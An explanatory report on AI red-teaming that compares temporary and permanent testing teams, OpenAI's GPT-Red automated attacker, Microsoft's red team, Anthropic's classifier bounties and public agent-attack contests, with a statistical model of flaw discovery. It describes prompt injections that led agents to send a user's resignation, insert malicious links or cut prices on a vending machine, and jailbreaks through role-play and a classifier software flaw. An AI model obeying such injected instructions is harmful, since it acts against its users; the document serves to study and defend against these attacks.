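OpenAI now repeats old attacks when preparing a release. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. These are the developer's own tests, and the result may be a poor guide to how Astra handles attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

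Retesting is hard to arrange with a temporary team because the testers may have left before the engineers finish the fixes. The sponsor can reserve part of the budget to bring the testers back for a few days. Otherwise, the engineers will probably check their own fixes.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

A developer can turn a conversation that exposed a flaw into a test and run it on every later version of the model. In the process Anthropic describes, experts first probe a threat informally, then settle on the inputs that work best. A language model then produces hundreds or thousands of variations of those inputs. People write prompts much more slowly. According to Ofcom, Anthropic once took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid online workers.

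Testers of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 found gaps in how the system handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more requests based on the ones the testers had written. It then used GPT-4 as a classifier to check that the system refused forbidden requests or rewrote them acceptably before generating an image.

Reusable tests are the main way a temporary exercise can have a lasting effect. Ahmad and colleagues call external red-teaming resource-intensive and see such tests as the way to get the most from it. But the tests reflect only what the team knew at the time, and both people's language and the attacks change. Some of the hospital's tests would also need replacing if doctors changed their advice on when to call an ambulance.

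### OpenAI's permanent list of testers

Recruiting a team for each release takes time. In September 2023 OpenAI set up a network of outside experts to call on when needed, instead of selecting new testers before every major release. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023) invited applications from people in fields including chemistry, child safety, law and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. Applications closed that December, and the company said it might reopen them.

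OpenAI keeps a permanent list of red-team members and forms a temporary team from it for each project. It chooses members whose knowledge fits the question, pays them for that project and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some members may work only five to ten hours a year, and none should expect to test every model. Between projects, members can discuss red-teaming methods with one another.

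OpenAI's arrangement resembles the UK Ministry of Defence's office with a permanent core and changing experts, except that the core is the developer's own staff. OpenAI can assemble a team faster and at more stages of development, including after release. It also says it will favour new perspectives in later campaigns, which should stop the same few people from testing everything. However, someone who works on the models for five hours a year will not remember much about how the previous one failed. OpenAI's staff have to keep track of past failures, and they also decide whom to invite back.

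### Three exercises compared

Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 experts to test GPT-4 during the six months before its release in 2023, and that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work. OpenAI describes its later testing of Astra as part of a continuing programme of attacks and repairs by people inside and outside the company, which is less like a single campaign.

The DEF CON event was much larger, with 2,244 people testing eight language models over two and a half days on 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports 17,469 conversations, about eight per person. The participants included 220 community-college students and others from organisations usually left out when new technologies first appear.

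The US Defense Department's exercise, announced in January 2025, had a narrower purpose. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had also helped run the DEF CON event, brought together more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed forces. They compared how well three language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice through a chatbot. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, they produced more than 800 findings. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department plans to build reusable test data from the programme.

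| Exercise | Testers | Target | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert campaign before release | 50 invited experts | GPT-4 | 10 to 40 hours per person over six months | Ofcom |
| Public event at DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 participants | Eight language models, 21 topics | 17,469 conversations in two and a half days | OODA Loop, Business Wire |
| Defense Department exercise | More than 200, including clinicians | Three language models, two medical uses | More than 800 findings | OrangeSlices AI |

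The exercises can't be ranked by these numbers, because hours, conversations and findings measure different things. Most of the conversations at DEF CON may have revealed no flaws. The Defense Department's findings were "potential vulnerabilities and biases" (quoted in Defense One, 2025), so some may have been harmless or duplicates.

According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants at DEF CON had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. Each of GPT-4's experts had between 12 and 48 times as long. An expert could follow a suspicion for days, while a contestant who tried every task had an average of less than two and a half minutes for each. If every contestant used one full session, their total was about 1,870 hours, which is within the range of 500 to 2,000 hours for GPT-4's experts.

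The next DEF CON event, in 2024, required more careful work. Shea-Blymyer explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find flaws not mentioned in the model card, a short description of what a model should do. CSET welcomed this attention to process and rigour in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*. Other competitions instead measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.

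### What experts, ordinary users and crowds find

Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to non-experts. Scientists who examined the o1 models' plans for biological experiments could judge whether the steps would work and whether they were safe in a laboratory. Most contestants at DEF CON could not have done this, even with more time.

But experts tend to ask questions as experts do. The DEF CON report found that some of the most successful attacks looked much like normal use. Participants asked the model to tell a story or play a role, or wrote as if they were authorities, and the model went along with them even when they were wrong. People also tell a chatbot about their preferences and personal circumstances, and can unintentionally steer it towards the answer they want. A patient might write that his chest pain is surely indigestion because he had it last year, and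 the chatbot might agree. An emergency doctor would see the danger in that reply but might never think to write the patient's message.

A crowd is useful mainly because its members differ. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the DEF CON report, told ITPro Today that public events bring in more perspectives than a typical professional red team does. But even a large crowd can lack variety, since two thousand English-speaking visitors to a hacking conference may share many of the same blind spots. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence set out to recruit a varied group. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) says that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. The organisers wanted to fill a gap, because most red-teaming had focused on the West, according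 to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024).

The Defense Department's clinicians were both experts and ordinary users. Doctors and nurses are most likely to rely on a summary of clinical notes, and they can also notice when it has left out an allergy. But if patients will use the advice chatbot, a clinician has to imagine what a frightened patient would write. The hospital group could avoid this problem by asking volunteers from its waiting rooms to type messages about invented symptoms and having the emergency doctor and the pharmacist judge the replies.

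## What does a permanent AI red team do?

A permanent AI red team attacks products before their release, as a temporary one does, but it also works between releases. It maintains a collection of attacks and the software to run them, retests products after updates, and follows what real attackers are doing. It can also advise designers before they build anything, and remember what went wrong in the past.

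Microsoft has kept a permanent AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's work has changed. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning model. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Microsoft began building language models into many of its products, and the team increasingly tested for harmful content as well. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

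That is only about 20 operations a year. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A review is not a red-team operation, but the number suggests that more products could use the team's attention than it can test, so even a permanent team has to choose among them.

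### How Microsoft's team chooses what to attack

The team describes every attack or failure under the same five headings: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises a user's email, and the actor a scammer. The scammer's method is to send an email containing a hidden instruction, which makes the assistant add a malicious link to its summary. The weakness is that language models often can't distinguish instructions from the material they are processing, and the impact may be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

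In some operations, the red team plays an ordinary user, such as someone who has lost a loved one or talks about self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it.

When planning an operation, the team starts with the impact and works backwards to how someone could cause it. The hospital group could start from a patient who stays at home with a heart attack because the chatbot sounded reassuring, then list the conversations, wrong records and software faults that could lead to this. The team also considers what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not be able to decode encoded messages, so attacking it with them would waste time. The same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

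Working backwards can lead the team to flaws outside the model. In a product that used AI to process videos, the team found an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems. The team would have missed this flaw if it had only typed prompts. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

A four-week team could plan in the same way, using the same five headings, but it would find other parts of the Microsoft team's work much harder to copy.

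### Tools, retesting and memory

As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that stores prompts, rewrites them, runs automated attacks and scores the answers. A temporary team can use PyRIT but would hardly have had time to build it. Because AI models behave somewhat randomly, testers can also use the tool to repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it works. Repeated tests still take human effort. When the team tested an image generator for gender bias, it generated 50 images from each prompt, and people labelled them by hand.

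Other developers now use some of this work. Microsoft (2025) says its AI Red Teaming Agent, which tests models and the products built on them, reuses PyRIT's attack strategies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes another tool, RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can repeat as a system changes.

The red team finds risks for the product teams to fix. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect such cycles to end, because they believe a determined enough attacker can always get past a model's safeguards. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

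The team can build on its earlier work, as its list of ways that AI agents can fail shows. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software.) The 2025 version was largely a set of predictions, which the team revised after 12 months of operations. According to Microsoft (2026), that experience had confirmed some of the predictions, disproved others, and revealed failures that nobody had predicted. The new version added seven failures. The team also gave agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen a separate category, which the old list lacked. A team formed in 2026 could have written a good list, but not by checking its own earlier predictions.

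Microsoft says its team's varied experience helps it recognise threats and adapt quickly to new ones. This is plausible, but Microsoft does not compare the team's performance with a temporary team's.

Permanent staff also need outside help. AI models can judge fairly well whether an answer contains hate speech, but they are less reliable on medicine or biological weapons, so the team has called in experts. It has also worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that Microsoft is assembling a network of outside specialists for niche subjects. This would resemble OpenAI's arrangement of a permanent core and temporary experts.

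### Attacking a product that people already use

Some permanent testing continues after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects its browser agent, which can read pages and click on things for the user. An AI model searches for prompt injections that work against the agent. When it finds a new kind, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and may also change the monitoring or other safeguards around the agent.

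One attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an automatic out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After OpenAI's attacking model found a new class of prompt injections, the company retrained the agent and gave the new version to all Atlas users.

OpenAI also imitates attacks that it sees outsiders using. Its own attacking model has an advantage over theirs because it has access to the agent's private reasoning, which shows why an attack failed. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the update helped. It doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, in which case the testing would never be finished. Google DeepMind also has permanent testers. According to Business Standard, its specialist teams attack its models by hand alongside automated tests.

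### From the first idea to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues want red-teaming to start much earlier, before anyone has written any code, and to continue until the organisation withdraws the system. They divide a system's life into seven stages:

| Stage | What a red team would examine | A question for the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI at all | Would more nurses on the telephone line work better? |
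| Design | How the parts interact and how people might misuse or over-rely on them | What happens if the nurse is busy? |
| Data | Missing groups, bias, privacy and tampering | Do the leaflets cover symptoms in babies? |
| Development | Outside code, tools and the training process | Who can change the rule about chest pain? |
| Deployment | Failed updates, heavy use and unexpected users | What do patients see if an update fails? |
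| Maintenance | Gradual decline and alarms that staff ignore | Has the chatbot become worse since last winter? |
| Retirement | Leftover data and lost knowledge | Who will tell the next system's builders what went wrong? |

The stages concern the whole system, but Majumdar and colleagues also want the model tested separately, with findings shared between the two sets of tests. If the hospital learned that many patients wrote in a second language, its testers should try more such messages on the model. If the model then misread them, the hospital should reconsider whether those patients could use the chatbot safely.

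A permanent team is better placed than a series of temporary ones to cover all seven stages because it would already know, for example, why the designers had rejected a safer option two years earlier. But it might be reluctant to criticize a design it had advised on.

Majumdar and colleagues argue for testing at all seven stages, but they did not compare organisations that do this with others that don't. They acknowledge that this testing would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not always suit AI. A small team might cover all seven stages only superficially.

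### How employers narrow the work

In practice, many red teams start late. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work on generative AI. They included company employees, outside contractors, engineers who doubled as testers, and university researchers. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviewers recruited them through social networks and then through earlier interviewees' contacts. The sample is too small and informal to show how common any problem is, and not everyone in it belonged to a permanent team, but the interviews do illustrate the pressure testers can face.

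One safety researcher began the day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats. He then planned tests with colleagues, set up a test environment, simulated attacks and wrote a report suggesting improvements. Another man's work was much narrower. His company's AI commented on people's social media posts, and he and three colleagues each watched for a different set of keywords.

Cybersecurity companies traditionally separate the red team from the blue team, which defends the system. In several of the organisations Ren and colleagues studied, the same people did both jobs. This may speed up repairs, because whoever finds a flaw can also suggest how to fix it. But it can make the attacks less imaginative. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws in predictable places. The knowledge that permanent teams gain from working closely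 with developers for years could make this worse.

Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming started only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding can mean expensive changes and a delay. One contractor's team found that it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-forecasting system. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's basic design, and the organisation's leaders angrily ordered the team to stop. At another company, a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

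Rules can also narrow the work. One outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Such a test provides little information about harms that are not on the list. An engineer at an online shop said that her company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

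Some of these teams were also too weak to resist. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who had to look at disturbing material. In one company, men who found it distressing to test for pornography left or moved to other work, and women gradually replaced them. A team whose members keep leaving will lose a lot of knowledge, even if the team itself is permanent.

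Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, as Majumdar and colleagues do, and more research into the people who will use the product. Few of the interviewees used such research, and they gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, complaining that the tools were inaccurate or did not suit their needs. The interviews took place before OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red, the attacking model described earlier.

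### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Earlier automated attackers struggled with prompt injections, partly because an attacker's goal could be almost anything, from a reply in the wrong language to a leaked file, and no single automatic grader could recognise success in every case. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by generating the grading automatically. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on a far larger scale, using about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's largest rounds of training after a model's initial training.

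Each round starts with a defending model doing an ordinary task, such as reading email or editing code. The training software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert something, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as obtaining private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result before submitting a final version. If that version changes anything a real outsider could not control, it scores zero. Otherwise, GPT-Red scores if the attack succeeds, and the defender scores if it resists the attack and finishes the task. The software then adjusts both models to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. As the defender improves, the old attacks stop working, so GPT-Red has to find others.

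In early experiments with only one defender model, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many different defenders. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses.

### What OpenAI claims, and what outsiders have checked

OpenAI repeated a 2025 contest in which people had tried to attack AI agents. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red's training explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could practise on the defender. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number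 of practice attempts.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company's most striking figure is that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, still work on the new model. Other tests give very different results:

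| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Less than 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Less than 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Strong attacks, tasks and subjects kept out of training | From 11% to nearly 50% | Wallace and colleagues |
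| The human contestants' old attacks | None | Wallace and colleagues |

GPT-Red's lowest rate is for the kind of attack that GPT-5.6 was trained to resist. The attacks kept out of training better indicate how GPT-5.6 would handle unfamiliar attacks, although OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest ones, and automatic grading errors may explain some of the failures. The human attacks are a weak test because people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

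Outsiders have confirmed only a little of this. MIT Technology Review reports that a separate group of researchers found an attack very similar to GPT-Red's false entry in a model's notes at around the same time. This is good evidence that the weakness is real and that people could find it without GPT-Red, though OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the results "very promising", but she was commenting on OpenAI's figures, not on tests of her own.

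OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, to keep it away from real attackers, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the company's help. A permanent public team could repeat them if OpenAI gave it access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already publishes Inspect, an evaluation framework that Wallace and colleagues cite. A permanent public team could also try attacks found in one company's model on its competitors' models.

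### Can GPT-Red replace a permanent team?

GPT-Red changed its methods as the defenders improved, rather than repeating a list of known attacks, and some of its more complicated attacks appeared only late in training. It also seems to have kept its older skills. In OpenAI's experiments, later versions of an attacker were generally better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders. This gives GPT-Red a kind of continuity, and OpenAI can run it as often as it is willing to pay for the computing.

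However, people decided what counted as an attack, which goals GPT-Red pursued and where it could insert text. Wallace and colleagues say that the contest doesn't show GPT-Red to be better than humans in general, since people may find situations or classes of attack that it would not. It has also had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not very good at attacks that need back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers find easy. OpenAI therefore sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it search for variations.

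GPT-Red can keep testing as a permanent team does, but only within a threat model that people have written. Microsoft's team revised its threat model when it decided that agents that operate a computer's screen needed their own category. GPT-Red also can't tell a manager that a product shouldn't exist, or find out why engineers never fixed a problem identified last year.

The hospital group can't use GPT-Red, but it could get some continuity from simpler software. Its temporary testers could save their attacks in PyRIT, and an engineer could rerun them whenever the developer updated the model. A clinician would still have to read the answers, and somebody would have to notice when patients started using the chatbot in ways the testers hadn't tried, such as sending photographs of a rash.

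## How much can a short exercise find?

A four-week exercise on the hospital chatbot would probably find most of its flaws but miss most of the rare ones. A simple mathematical model of the search, called the discovery model here, shows why. Suppose testers come across flaw i at a steady rate of rᵢ per hour of work. The chance that they find it within T hours is:

1 − exp(−rᵢT)

The term exp(−rᵢT) is the chance that the flaw never turns up in that time. Adding the results for all the flaws gives the number testers can expect to find. Dividing this by the total number of flaws gives the coverage, the share of a system's real flaws that testing has found.

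Suppose the chatbot has 100 flaws, of which 60 are easy to find, 30 are medium and 10 are rare. Testers come across each easy flaw about once in 50 hours, each medium one about once in 500 hours and each rare one about once in 5,000 hours. An easy flaw might be that the chatbot agrees with anyone who calls chest pain indigestion. A rare one might appear only when a patient with kidney disease takes two particular drugs and one of them is missing from the record. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true ones for a real system.

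Six people working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 960 hours, while two permanent testers working the same weekly hours for 46 weeks a year put in 3,680.

| Flaws | Rate per hour | Found by six people in four weeks | Found by two people in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 0.02 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 30 medium | 0.002 | 25.6 | 30.0 |
| 10 rare | 0.0002 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| All 100 | | 87.3 | 95.2 |

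The permanent pair works nearly four times as many hours but finds only about eight more flaws. The six-person team finds 71 flaws in its first week and 16 in the next three. At the start, it needs about 48 minutes of work to find a new flaw. By the end of the fourth week, it needs about 96 hours, or two full working days for all six people.

The hospital might reasonably stop there if all flaws were equally serious. Patients could also run into a flaw often even if testers find it only once in 5,000 hours. If 1,000 patients a day each used the chatbot for ten minutes, they would use it for 5,000 hours a month. Patients aren't trying to break the chatbot, so they might find some flaws less often than testers do, but they would still find them long before the permanent pair. The pair would need about 11,500 hours, or just over three years, to have a 90% chance of finding any particular flaw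 this rare.

### When fresh people beat more hours

The comparison so far assumes that both teams could find every flaw given enough time. Suppose instead that the permanent pair has a blind spot for a tenth of the flaws of each kind: six easy, three medium and one rare. Perhaps both testers have used the chatbot for so long that they phrase every question the way it handles best. They would never find those ten flaws, however long they tested, so they could find at most 90. In a year they would find about 86, slightly fewer than the newcomers find in four weeks. A blind spot covering just over 8% of the flaws is enough to cancel the pair's advantage.

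Newcomers have blind spots too. They may not know, for instance, that the appointment calendar works differently on public holidays. How much a fresh team adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the permanent pair. If the hospital already had the pair and could pay for another 960 hours of testing, the pair would find less than one more flaw on average in those hours, while a fresh team with no blind spot would find between nine and ten. A fresh team with exactly the same blind spot would do no better than the pair.

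### Estimating what the testers missed

A real hospital doesn't know how many flaws its chatbot has, so it has to use the flaws testers found to estimate how many they missed. There are several ways to do this, but all of them can give very inaccurate estimates when people are attacking a system on purpose.

Suppose testers send the chatbot 1,500 randomly chosen patient messages about chest pain, and it never discourages urgent care. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In general, when n random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the chatbot received 1,000 such messages a day, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean an average of two dangerous answers a day.

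This bound is not useful for estimating the risk from an attacker, who keeps changing messages until one works rather than picking them at random. It is also too low when the trials resemble each other. If the 1,500 messages were really 30 complaints, each reworded 50 times, and all the rewordings of a complaint succeeded or failed together, the hospital would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 10%. Adding another team would hardly help if it took its messages from the same list.

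Repeated findings can also be used to estimate the chance that the next finding will be new. Suppose the six testers log every flaw they hit, including those they already know about. In the discovery model, four weeks of work would produce about 1,211 entries covering 87 different flaws, around ten of which would appear only once. The chance that the next entry is a new flaw is roughly the share of entries that belong to flaws seen only once, which here is 10/1,211, or less than 1%. About 13 flaws would still be missing, but they turn up so seldom that the next entry is unlikely to be one of them. The hospital therefore couldn't conclude from the low chance of a new finding that the job was nearly finished.

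Skilled attackers make this estimate too high if they drop a trick as soon as it works, because too many flaws then appear only once in the log. The estimate is too low if they keep using the trick or if testers share notes, because both produce too many repeats. A competition that pays only for the first report of each flaw may discard the repeats, in which case every flaw appears once and the estimate is a meaningless 100%.

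With two teams, the hospital can use the method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Team A finds 40 flaws, Team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of the 30 flaws that Team B found, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain.

This works only if the flaws one team finds are no more or less likely than other flaws to be found by the other team. If Team B read Team A's report and deliberately looked elsewhere, the overlap might fall to three, and the estimated total would rise to 400. If both teams worked from the same public collection of jailbreaks, the overlap might be 24 and the estimate only 50.

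Even teams that never communicate tend to find the same easy flaws. In the discovery model, two separate six-person teams would each find about 87 flaws in four weeks, with 82 in common. The formula would estimate a total of about 93, the number the teams had already found between them. Seven or eight flaws would still be undiscovered, nearly all of them rare. Unless the second team has been avoiding the first team's findings, the hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum.

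CSET would like red-team exercises to produce comparable numbers. It suggests testing an unprotected version of the model alongside the protected one, and measuring how much testers have to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of different versions. These numbers would help show whether protection is improving, but not how many flaws remain.

### Waiting for the next exercise

The discovery model also assumes that the chatbot stays the same. If the AI developer changes its model every month and the hospital holds an exercise every six months, a new flaw that appears at a random time exists for three months on average before the next exercise.

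An exercise may miss a flaw that is present. Each exercise has a 15% chance of missing a medium flaw, so testers take about four months on average to find one. The chance of missing a rare flaw is 83%, and the average wait is about two and a half years. If the hospital spread the same 1,920 hours evenly over the year, the wait would shrink most for easy flaws, from three months to about ten days. It would drop from four months to about three for medium flaws and hardly change for rare ones.

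Software can provide some of this continuity by rerunning old attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but this does little to reveal new flaws.

The hospital can't assume that a newer model is safer, either. Astra did much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, but the company had worked specifically on jailbreak resistance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attack, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort developers put into safeguards matters far more.

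### No universal jailbreak in two months, then one in a week

Anthropic has tested its classifiers, AI models that monitor what goes into and comes out of Claude and block harmful content, through a bounty programme. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions.

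Anthropic then held a public trial in February 2025. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

| | Bounty programme | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
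| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to the public |
| Estimated work | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after learning which answers passed | Automated grading during the attempt |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The systems also differed. The prototype in the bounty programme refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to release. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The public trial probably used this improved version, because it was also limited to chemical weapons. An attacker in the public trial faced fewer questions, got faster feedback and probably met a system less prone to refuse. Nobody can tell from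 the two results which of these changes explains the different outcomes.

Perhaps none of them did. Suppose both systems were equally strong and attackers found one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work, as in the public trial. A programme of 4,720 hours would still have had a 28% chance of finding none. This calculation treats everyone's hours as equally productive, which they were not, but it shows that a single exercise that finds no jailbreak proves little.

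The hours are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports, which they say may have made the total too high. The participant count for the public trial apparently leaves out people who tried the first question and failed, since a chart shows that 339 people passed it.

Another problem is deciding which queries to count. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper on a successor system, counts a person's queries as red-teaming only if the classifiers refused more than 5% of them, because some people with access might have been using the model for something else.

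The bounty programme provides evidence that some flaws are much harder to find than others. At least 30 reports produced a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four did so for the hardest. A shorter programme might have found no way to get an answer to the hardest question, and its sponsor could have wrongly concluded that the system was completely protected.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The results give his objection some support, because nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

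Anthropic uses a strict standard because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. Under a stricter grading standard, the most successful participant got full answers to only six of the ten questions, even after combining several reports. If that person had a 60% chance of getting a full answer for each of ten necessary steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the person can't fill the gaps from another source. The hospital should not use Anthropic's standard, because one bad answer about chest pain could kill somebody.

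Sharma and colleagues also believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied, because participants had learned to exploit the grading rules. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that let part of an answer through after a classifier had flagged it. Participants had been attacking the classifiers, but this flaw in the surrounding software could have been just as useful to a real attacker.

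When a later bounty programme ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one that tested the same type of safeguard on Claude Opus 4. This keeps some of their experience, but also any blind spots they share.

### Two competitions to attack AI agents

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public contests to attack AI systems, held a much larger event with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 of the attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The agents used 22 different AI models in 44 invented scenarios, and people made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had specified.

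Most of those successes must have been repeats of earlier ones against the same model in the same scenario. Even if every model had faced every scenario, there would have been only 968 pairs of model and scenario, with an average of 64 successes each. The repeats helped to show how often attacks worked, but a smaller contest could probably have found most of the same weaknesses.

The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them again on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. This conflicts with the discovery model's assumption of steady rates, because others can quickly reuse an attack that may have taken a long time to find.

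In a later three-week contest on the same platform, participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

For each model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in a straight line as people made more attempts. This is consistent with the discovery model, because Dziemian and colleagues counted successful attacks, many of which used the same idea. In the discovery model, the number of different flaws found levels off, but the total number of hits keeps rising in a straight line because the easy flaws keep turning up. For several models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps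 because someone had found a strategy that worked well and then reused it.

Counting scenarios gives a better idea of coverage. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, leaving 24 unbroken. If they had spread their attempts evenly and at random, each scenario would have received about 324, and the upper bound on the success rate in an unbroken scenario would be about 0.9%. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so even that bound is doubtful.

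The contest also supports the case for bringing in new people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. The widest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four widest families came entirely from one person, a different person in each case, while nine people contributed to the fifth. A contest with half as many people, chosen at random, would on average have missed two of those four families. However, the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, which tends to put one person's variations together, so other people may have had the same ideas but worded them differently.

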